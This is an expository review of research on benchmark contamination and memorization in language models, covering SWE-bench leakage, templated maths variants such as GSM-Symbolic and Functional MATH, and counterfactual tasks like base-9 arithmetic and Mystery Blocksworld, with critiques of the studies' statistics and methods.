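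When researchers don't match new problems to published ones in difficulty, it is hard to tell how much of a drop in accuracy comes from memorization. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Three recent models solved 84% to 90% of published problems, and their accuracy was 30 to 64 points lower on new ones. Shelat and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to memorization. But one published problem requires the third-to-last symbol to be an *a*, while its new counterpart requires this of the fourth-to-last and also forbids a certain pattern. Moving the required position by one alone doubles the number of states the machine needs, from 8 to 16. The models might have failed many of the new problems even if they had never seen the old ones.

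### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix reported problems, called issues, from 12 public Python projects, including Django. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand. All the original fixes are public, so they may be in the training data, and a model with web access could look them up during the test.

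Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the name of the project and the text of the issue, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified. To find out how much of this came from memory, Liang and colleagues asked the same question about other sets of issues. These are the average results for all ten models, calculated from their published figures:

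| Source of the issues | Correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas | 50% |

A score of 50% on the newer issues suggests that models can often work out the file from the description and a general knowledge of the project. The extra 17 points on SWE-bench Verified need another explanation. Issues that mention the file don't seem to account for the gap, since they make up about a quarter of each of the four sets, and o3 showed the same pattern when Liang and colleagues left them out.

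They infer both memory of particular tasks and a bias toward the 12 projects, but their numbers support the first better than the second. If special familiarity with those projects helped, newer issues from them should have been easier than issues from other popular projects, and they were not.

SWE-bench also allows shortcuts other than memory. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 repairs by an early system based on GPT-4. In about a third of the cases, the issue text contained the complete solution.

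### Repairing code under new names

Identifying the buggy file is only one part of a repair. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, studied the whole task by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes (a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), and reordered and rewrote some of the code near the bug. Tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code worked as before and still contained the bug.

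Three models' solve rates were 6.0 to 11.2 points lower in the disguised projects. A fourth model's rate fell by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Changing only the names lowered the first three models' rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by 2 points at most. This fits the distinction between exact recall and broader familiarity, since a model that had memorized only the exact wording of the issues should have lost more when that wording changed.

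The loss may not come from memory, however. Good names help anyone read code, and a newcomer can learn more from "query" than from "ledger". Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 tasks that appeared after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise does not make tasks harder. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. A quarter of 19 is fewer than five tasks, and random variation could easily offset a loss that small.

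Sometimes familiarity with a project lets a model reach the same result with less work. In one Django task, a model produced the same repair in both versions of the project, but it needed 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised version.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for stopping. The first is that many of the remaining unsolved tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests checked for details missing from the task description, so correct repairs failed.

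The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one Django task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the repair, including the line numbers, when the prompt contained little more than the task's ID.

These two faults make each other worse. The tests for another Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who didn't know this could have fixed the problem properly and still failed. OpenAI's findings show that contamination is widespread among leading models, but OpenAI did not estimate how much it inflates their scores.

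A replacement test can reduce the effect of memorization and still measure the skill badly. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, for similar reasons.

### Rephrased questions in the training data

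To keep test questions out of their training data, the developers of Qwen2.5-Coder removed text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with certain benchmarks (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*). Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that paraphrasing or translating a question is enough to get it past such filters. After training on rephrased test questions, a fairly small 13-billion-parameter model scored about as well as GPT-4 on the benchmarks those questions came from.

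Rephrased test items in the training data also shrink the variant gap, since the model may already know the new wording. Training on the original wording can help with variants too. Guan and colleagues trained a model on programs from a benchmark, then tested it on equivalent versions with different variable names and structure. They report that the training moderately affected its results on these versions. The gap between original and variant would therefore have understated the contamination.

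Newly written questions avoid this problem as long as they stay private. Zhang and colleagues initially withheld GSM1k from the public, though they had to send the problems to companies such as OpenAI to test those companies' models. They promised to publish the full set by June 2025, so the training data of models trained since then may include it.

### Whether contamination matters less in larger training sets

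A few test questions among trillions of words of training data could plausibly have little effect. One result from the GSM1k study supports this. The Llemma models' published training data contained a small number of GSM8K problems, and the models gave the test text a high probability, yet they did about as well on the new GSM1k problems as on the GSM8K ones.

Other evidence suggests that newer models have memorized more. Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before each change in a SWE-bench Verified repair and asked them to continue it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 12.1% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus, from 2025, did so in 31.6%. However, a model that is better at programming would also guess more short passages correctly, and this test had no comparison set of new code. In a related test that did have a comparison set, Liang and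 colleagues deleted whole functions and asked Claude 4 Opus to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 35% of the model's five-token sequences matched the real code, compared with 18% on mostly newer issues from the same projects.

None of these comparisons varies only the amount of training data, so they cannot show whether larger training sets dilute contamination. Memory also adds less to a score when a model can already solve most of the problems. This could be why the strongest models showed no clear gap on grade-school arithmetic while newer ones lost several points on disguised software projects, though the unhelpful new names may account for part of that loss.

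## Templates that change names and numbers

Zhang and colleagues paid people to write and check 1,205 new arithmetic problems. Templates are cheaper because one template can turn a single published problem into thousands of versions, each with its own correct answer.

### How a question becomes a template

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of the templates that Mirzadeh and colleagues made for GSM-Symbolic. In the problem, a cook peels shrimps at a steady rate and sautés them in batches, and the solver has to find the total time. Building the template takes five steps:

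1. Mark the slots. These are the cook's name, the food, the number peeled per minute (*p*), the batch size (*b*), the minutes per batch (*t*) and the total to prepare (*n*).
2. Set a range for each number. Here *p* runs from 4 to 15, *b* from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, *t* from 5 to 20, and *n* from 60 to 200 in steps of 10.
3. Add constraints. Both *p* and *b* must divide *n* exactly.
4. Write the answer as a function of the slots: *n*/*p* + (*n*/*b*) × *t*.
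5. Have a program draw values at random, discard any that break a constraint, and compute the answer for the rest.

Peeling 90 shrimps at 6 a minute and cooking them 30 at a time for 10 minutes takes 15 + 3 × 10 = 45 minutes. Peeling 140 clams at 14 a minute and cooking them 35 at a time for 19 minutes takes 10 + 4 × 19 = 86 minutes. The template allows about 2,100 sets of numbers, not counting changes of name or food.

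The constraints keep the reasoning the same. Without them, the program could generate a problem with 140 clams in batches of 50, which makes 2.8 batches. The solver would then have to decide whether a partly filled batch takes the full time, which the original problem doesn't require.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that each template gave the original answer when filled in with the original numbers. They also read ten random versions from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

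Mistakes are easier to make when the problems are more complicated. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for part of MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high school competitions. They call the result MATH(), and later researchers call it Functional MATH. One original problem has two spinners, one labeled 2 to 5 and the other labeled with the odd numbers from 1 to 9. It asks for the probability that the product of the two spins is a two-digit even number. A solver can list all 20 products to get the answer, 7/20.

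The template can generate versions with products of up to ten digits, which require multiplying five-digit numbers. It can also add numbers to the first spinner while leaving the stated number of sections at four. GPT-4 solved the original and replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, which Srivastava and colleagues took as a sign that its first answer was spurious. But a solver who fully understood the original might also give up on 20 or more products of five-digit numbers.

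### Counting a problem only if every version is solved

Srivastava and colleagues generated three new versions of each problem and defined two measures. Functional accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves in the original form and in all three new versions. The reasoning gap is the percentage by which functional accuracy falls below accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 originals and got all four forms right for 541 of them, so its reasoning gap was 58%, the smallest of any model they tested. The largest was 80%. They interpret a gap of 0% as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as full memorization.

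This interpretation is flawed because a model that sometimes makes mistakes will have a gap even if it has memorized nothing. Suppose a model solves any version of any problem with probability *q*, independently each time. Its accuracy on the originals is *q*, its functional accuracy is *q*<sup>*k*+1</sup>, and its reasoning gap is 1 − *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. When *q* is 90% and there are three new versions, the model gets all four forms right 66% of the time, which is a gap of 27%. When *q* is 50%, the gap is 88%. Gaps should therefore be larger on harder problems even without memorization. Srivastava and colleagues found this pattern and suggested that models rely more on memorization to solve hard problems.

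However, independent mistakes cannot explain most of the gaps they found. If such mistakes caused GPT-4's 58% gap over three new versions, it would solve each version about 75% of the time, and its gap with only one new version would be 25%. But the gaps were already close to their final size with one version. The models failed the new versions consistently, possibly because of memorized answers, harder numbers or faulty templates. Srivastava and colleagues also used simple prompts that did not ask the models to reason step by step, and warn that better prompting would probably shrink the gaps.

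The test also made the gap look smaller by including problems that could not be varied, whose "new versions" were identical to the original. These made up 239 of the 541 problems that GPT-4 solved in every form. Without those 239, GPT-4's gap would be about 72%.

*VAR-MATH* shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Yao and colleagues generated up to five versions of each problem in AMC23, a set of contest problems. They report a strict score, which gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version, and a loose score, which is the average over versions. Light-R1-7B-DS scored 78.6% on the original problems, but its strict score was 54.9% and its loose score was 75.8%. For the six smaller models, scores fell by an average of 48% under strict scoring, which is the figure in the paper's abstract, and 15% under loose scoring.

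Strict scoring is reasonable for measuring a model's reliability. But the same rule should then apply to the original questions in the comparison, for example by asking each one five times and giving credit only if all five answers are right.

### GSM-Symbolic and its claim about reasoning

In GSM-Symbolic, the best-known study of this kind, Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems and tested 25 models, all of them now old. Of these, 22 scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

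GSM-Symbolic also made some problems longer. One asks for the price of a phone call whose per-minute rate drops after 10 minutes. The first longer version adds a second rate cut after 25 minutes, and the next also adds a discount on bills over $10. The longer versions take more steps to solve, so they are not isomorphic variants. The accuracy of Gemma2-9b-it, a small Google model, fell from 79% to 68% with one added clause and 42% with two. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 93% without added clauses and 94% with two.

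Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The results for o1-preview and GPT-4o fit this hypothesis poorly, at least for problems without irrelevant information. Chance or harder arithmetic could also explain the drops for the weaker models.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov examined both possibilities in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). They compared each model's score on the 100 originals with its average on the new versions. Only four of the 25 differences were statistically significant, and one of those was an improvement. When they tested groups of seven models together, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

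They also found that the example template in the GSM-Symbolic paper could not produce the problem it came from. The original problem has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but the template requires at least 100 toys and at least 85 bouncy balls. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the same change of numbers changed the estimate by less than one point. The estimates for both models come from a single template, so they show that arithmetic could matter but not how much it did.

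Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's answers. They found that 98.9% of its equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower the model's accuracy by about 2 points, but it fell by 8.

In a later version of their paper, they accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a grade-school problem will solve it whatever the names are, so each answer should not be treated as a weighted coin toss. They report that Gemma2-9b sometimes solved an original problem and then failed it with new names. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show whether the model has seen the originals, because a model that makes occasional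 random mistakes will be inconsistent either way.

### Rerunning the test with better statistics

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models on the same questions. They left out OpenAI's models and one other, so no model they tested had more than 27 billion parameters.

A model that misunderstands the story in the cooking problem may fail all 50 versions of it, so the 50 results are not independent evidence. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty and estimates how much the odds of success differ between the originals and the new versions for templates of equal difficulty. Phi-2's odds of solving a new version were about a quarter of its odds of solving an original.

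The estimate also depends on which 100 problems the researchers happened to use. To measure this uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the set, allowing repeats, and fitted the mixed model to them. They did this 2,000 times for each AI model and counted a change as significant if at least 97.5% of the usable estimates had the same sign.

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and none did significantly better. With 20 tests, a few results may be significant by chance. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only Phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant.

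Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop was about 5 points. With only 100 originals, even a drop of 7 points can fail to reach significance, as it did for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the lack of a significant drop doesn't show that a model had no gap. The results are weak evidence about most individual models, but they suggest that the new versions were somewhat harder for these models as a group.

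The rerun also exposed what looks like a copying error in the GSM-Symbolic paper. The paper's main table lists identical scores and standard deviations on the new problems for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, Gemma-7b-it, and likewise for Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-instruct. Gemma-7b appears to lose 24 points in that table and Llama3-8b appears to gain 14, but in the rerun they lost 0.3 and 7.6 points. Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found, including the only improvement, depend on these doubtful scores.

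Długosz and colleagues then looked for causes of the drop. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they adjusted for this in the mixed model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They also tried four other prompts on all eight models. Two changed the wording or layout of the worked examples, and two asked for a short program instead of a written solution. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four.

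The gap between scores on the original and new versions can disappear for different reasons. Gemma-2-9b scored 61% on the new versions with the original prompt. With a prompt that listed the given quantities before the solution, it scored 71%, almost the same as on the originals, so it had the skill to solve many of the problems it had failed. Phi-2 went from 40% on the new versions to 67% when it wrote programs, which suggests that much of its trouble was with arithmetic. But Llama-3-8B's gap disappeared under one prompt because it did badly on both sets, scoring 21% on the originals and 17% on the new versions. Some gaps were also likely to shrink even with the same prompts, because Długosz and colleagues retested only the models with significant drops, and luck had probably enlarged some of those drops.

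The size of a gap also depends on which versions the program draws. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the hardest versions of 300 templates in arithmetic, finance and engineering. They changed one slot at a time to move a model's internal activity further from its activity during correct answers to other versions of the same problem. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on these versions as on randomly chosen ones. At moderate distances, the model Qwen-2.5-7B mostly made small arithmetic errors, but at large distances its whole solution often went wrong. A random sample can therefore miss serious failures. But low accuracy on the searched versions is poor evidence of memorization, because the method picks them for being difficult.

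### Adding a clause that should not matter

The most striking result in the GSM-Symbolic paper came from adding irrelevant information to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

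Every model did much worse on problems like this. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. These drops are far too large to be chance. When Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, the models they reported on mostly did no better.

It is less clear that the models were reasoning badly, because people usually mention things for a reason, and a reader could suppose that small kiwis don't count. Other failures are harder to excuse, such as o1-preview's answer to a problem in which Liam buys school supplies at current prices. The problem is to find what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices, although last year's prices don't affect what he pays now.

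In 2026, researchers reran the experiment to try to separate these two explanations. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 give each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions an extra clause that was meant to be irrelevant. This produced 945 usable questions. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each added clause was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It judged only 117 to be irrelevant, including a bulk discount that applied only to orders larger than the one in the question. One rejected clause gave last month's sale price for the same item.

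On the full set, GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed drops similar to those in the original study. On the 117 audited questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Since GPT-4o was also in the original study, the smaller drops can't be due only to newer models.

The audit is a weak point. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops disappeared with either auditor's selection, which makes the result more convincing. But both auditors were language models, and they may have labeled a clause ambiguous because it confuses language models. If so, the audit removed the questions that would have revealed the weakness. Many people would, for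 example, consider last month's sale price irrelevant to what something costs today. Asking people to solve the rejected questions could test this.

### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

Every version of a problem made from a good template can be solved the same way, so these versions cannot show whether a model would notice that its usual method no longer works. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* by hand-editing 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways, both of which change the answer. The simple edit keeps the solution method, while the hard edit makes the original method fail with a similarly small change to the text.

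One original problem has ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random to give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle seat presents second in only a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. In some attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the two conditions as the same and answered 1/12.

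The 18 models in the study are old, but the contrast between the two edits is still useful:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The hard edits do not produce isomorphic variants, and most of the edited problems require more advanced mathematics. The drop in the last column therefore reflects both harder problems and misapplied methods. To estimate the effect of misapplied methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization, by which they mean using a familiar method or assumption where it does not apply. The percentages are rough because the samples are small.

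The simple edits allow a better check for memorized problems. Huang and colleagues edited problems from both the training set and the test set of MATH. Accuracy should fall on both sets if the edits only make problems harder, but mainly on the training problems if a model has memorized them. MetaMath-13B, a math-trained model, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. This is strong evidence that its success on the training problems depended on having seen them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5 points on the training problems and 7 on the test problems, so either its drop has some other cause or it had seen both sets.

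Huang and colleagues found no gaps as large as those in Functional MATH and saw this as a sign of progress. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since they prompted every model to reason step by step and did not require it to solve several versions of a problem to get credit for that problem.

### What templates cannot vary, and training on them

A template changes the names and numbers in a problem but keeps the story, the order of the information and the steps needed to solve it. A model that has learned one procedure for problems about peeling and cooking can therefore solve all 2,100 versions, but it might still fail if the same calculation were about printing and binding books.

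Some questions have no useful template. Srivastava and colleagues discuss a MATH problem about Euler's polynomial *n*² − *n* + 41, which is interesting because it produces so many primes. Most other constants would spoil the question. They also rule out tests of common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension, where no formula can compute the new answer.

Developers can also train models on the templates. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, and a software library called Reasoning Gym can generate problems from them. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses the Reasoning Gym version as one of its tasks and counts a problem as solved if the final number is exactly right. Reinforcement learning needs automatic scoring like this. A model trained this way could have practiced every story in the test, though not with the same numbers. Its variant gap would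 be close to zero, even if it could not solve other problems that take the same steps.

To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues kept their templates private and planned to release three new sets of questions every quarter. This protects the code, but a developer could still train a model on the published questions, and each new set makes the pattern behind them easier to learn.

Training on templates can also teach skills that transfer to other problems. Mondorf and colleagues found that training models on different versions of a problem made them more robust to such changes, and that harder versions gave more consistent gains. But the benefit may be narrow. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from 50 of their templates with one added clause. The model became slightly better at problems from other templates with one added clause, but worse at problems with two added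 clauses.

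## Tasks with changed rules or disguised content

The usual method still works on variants made from templates. Researchers can instead change a task's rules so that the usual method gives a predictable wrong answer. Or they can keep the rules and disguise the task in different wording, which removes the cues a model normally uses to recognize the type of problem.

### Adding in base 9

The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9, where 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over.

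Wrong answers can help a tester work out what the model did. If the task is 27 + 35 in base 9, the correct answer is 63. A model that outputs 62 has probably added in base 10 as usual. A model that outputs 57 has probably converted both numbers to base 10 (25 + 32), added them correctly and forgotten to convert back. With some right answers, however, a tester can't tell whether the model followed the rule or ignored it. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both bases because no digit needs carrying. If a tester draws two-digit base-9 numbers at random, a model that ignored the rule would still get about 24% of the sums right.

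*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks in ordinary and altered forms. In the altered forms, the models had to add numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. They also had to give finger positions for chords on guitars with unusual tunings and draw conclusions from premises that contradict common sense.

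A model could fail such a task because it did not understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9, but a model still counting in base 10 would output 19. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. Passing shows that a model can apply the rule once, but not that it can apply it consistently over several steps.

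All four models did substantially worse on the altered tasks, and in arithmetic their accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks they still beat random guessing, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual rules. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 solved addition problems narrowed the gap but did not close it. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

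### Stating a rule or leaving the model to infer it

Newer models do much better on altered arithmetic. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K solutions and changes them in one of nine ways. One change adds a constant to every result, so that 123 + 10 might be 138 instead of 133. Another reverses the digits of every number, including the answer, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1, which is 322, and the answer is 223. The model received solved examples and either had to infer the rule from them or was also given a description of it.

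| Model | 512 examples, no rule | Rule, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |

A model that ignored the changes would score about 20%, because that share of the questions has the same answer either way. O'Brien and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5 72B's mistakes and found that, for most rules, it reverted to ordinary arithmetic less often as it saw more examples. Instead, it more often tried the new rule and got it wrong.

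Some of the descriptions are ambiguous, which may be why examples helped GPT-5 even when it had the rule. One description states only that the numeral system has changed to base 8. The intended method is to add 123 and 10 in base 10 and convert the result, 133, to 205. But a solver could reasonably read 123 and 10 as base-8 numbers, whose sum in base 8 is 133. The scoring would count 133 as a return to ordinary arithmetic.

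O'Brien and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to infer eight of the nine rules and tested it on the one held out. Its accuracy rose by 31 points when the held-out rule reversed the sign of the result, but fell by 25 points when it swapped two digits. Training on altered rules can therefore also produce test-specific competence.

### Letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and must change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l becomes i j k m. One study found that GPT-3 solved text-based analogies, including this type, about as well as people. Two pairs of critics (Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell) later tried these puzzles with a shuffled alphabet.

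Some letter-string puzzles use a shuffled alphabet, such as one that begins x y l k w b f z t n j. In this alphabet, x y l k becomes x y l w because w comes after k, so b f z t should become b f z n. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these puzzles than on ones with the ordinary alphabet. Critics argued that the models' earlier success on the ordinary puzzles had depended on how closely those puzzles resembled their training data.

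Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), who had run the original study, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that the shuffled version adds a second task, finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. It used the code to look up positions without being told to, and then did about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse.

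Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4 writing out its reasoning, though. It usually did so at length in the code condition, but in the condition without code it was told to give only the answer. The code condition also had only 120 problems, so a modest difference between GPT-4 and the human participants could have gone undetected.

Finding a letter's position seems to be a separate skill. Someone can see that the last letter moves forward by one and still lose their place in an unfamiliar list, whereas the next letter of the ordinary alphabet comes to mind easily. The critics could answer that general competence at analogies includes applying a relation to a newly given order. As with the four-card problem, the answer depends on how the tester defines the skill. Either way, a tester can ask the model separately which letter comes after t in the new order, much as Wu and colleagues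 did with base 9. If the model can't answer that, its failure on the full puzzle is poor evidence about its competence at analogies.

### Stacking blocks under other names

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a robot has to stack blocks in a given order. It can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks, but it can only move a block with nothing on top. Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but describes them in different words, including "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" (*AlgoPilot*, 2026). *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this disguise to test whether models plan abstractly or rely on the usual meanings of words such as "stack".

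Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks, both in plain words and disguised with misleading ones. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain versions and 0.8% of the disguised ones. None of the other ordinary models reached 5% on the disguised versions, even with a solved example. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain versions and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the misleading words with random strings and gave the rules in a formal notation.

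*PlanBench* (2022) attributes such drops in earlier models to pattern matching. Another possible explanation is that the models could plan but had trouble keeping track of what the new words meant. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a translation back into the ordinary words. GPT-4 then solved 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. It should have done roughly as well on both if it could use the translation reliably. Translating in both directions could introduce errors, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

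Disguising only part of a problem can make a model do worse. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 with all the original names, 19 with half of them and 16 with none. The renaming didn't change the length of each problem's shortest solution.

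Models that reason at length lose less accuracy on average when problems are disguised, though reasoning alone is not enough. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, solved 92% of ordinary problems and 18% of disguised ones. QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, did well on both, typically writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve a disguised problem. But two other reasoning models of moderate size solved 10% or less of the disguised problems.

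The strongest recent models have nearly closed the gap. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld. Many were far harder than the earlier problems, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld tasks. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Relative change |
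|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu, a specialized planning program that names cannot affect. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it consistently recognized four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, and never recognized the other four. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group, so recognition, which could have let it use practiced methods, does not explain how well it did. The model used many more tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes hit its token limit, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

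The latest scores on Mystery Blocksworld vary widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) reports 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5.4, both without outside tools. The disguise is probably not the main reason for GPT-5.4's low score, because the model solved only 21.3% of the problems in Depots, a domain with ordinary words. It also averaged 28% over four planning domains, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4's settings, such as how much it reasoned before answering, may explain its low scores better than its ability does.

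Some disguises are much harder than others. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a model to invent names that make other models' plans fail, and its names cut success by more than 70% in some tests. Low scores on names chosen for their difficulty are weak evidence of memorization, as with the searched versions of arithmetic templates. But these scores show that a high score with one set of random names doesn't guarantee success with every set.

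### Real and invented facts

A disguise can also replace familiar facts instead of familiar words. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictional versions of every text by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. Hand-written rules kept the texts consistent, so that the injured and the dead in an accident, for example, still added up to the new number of casualties. The model always received the text with the question, so it did not need to know anything about the topic.

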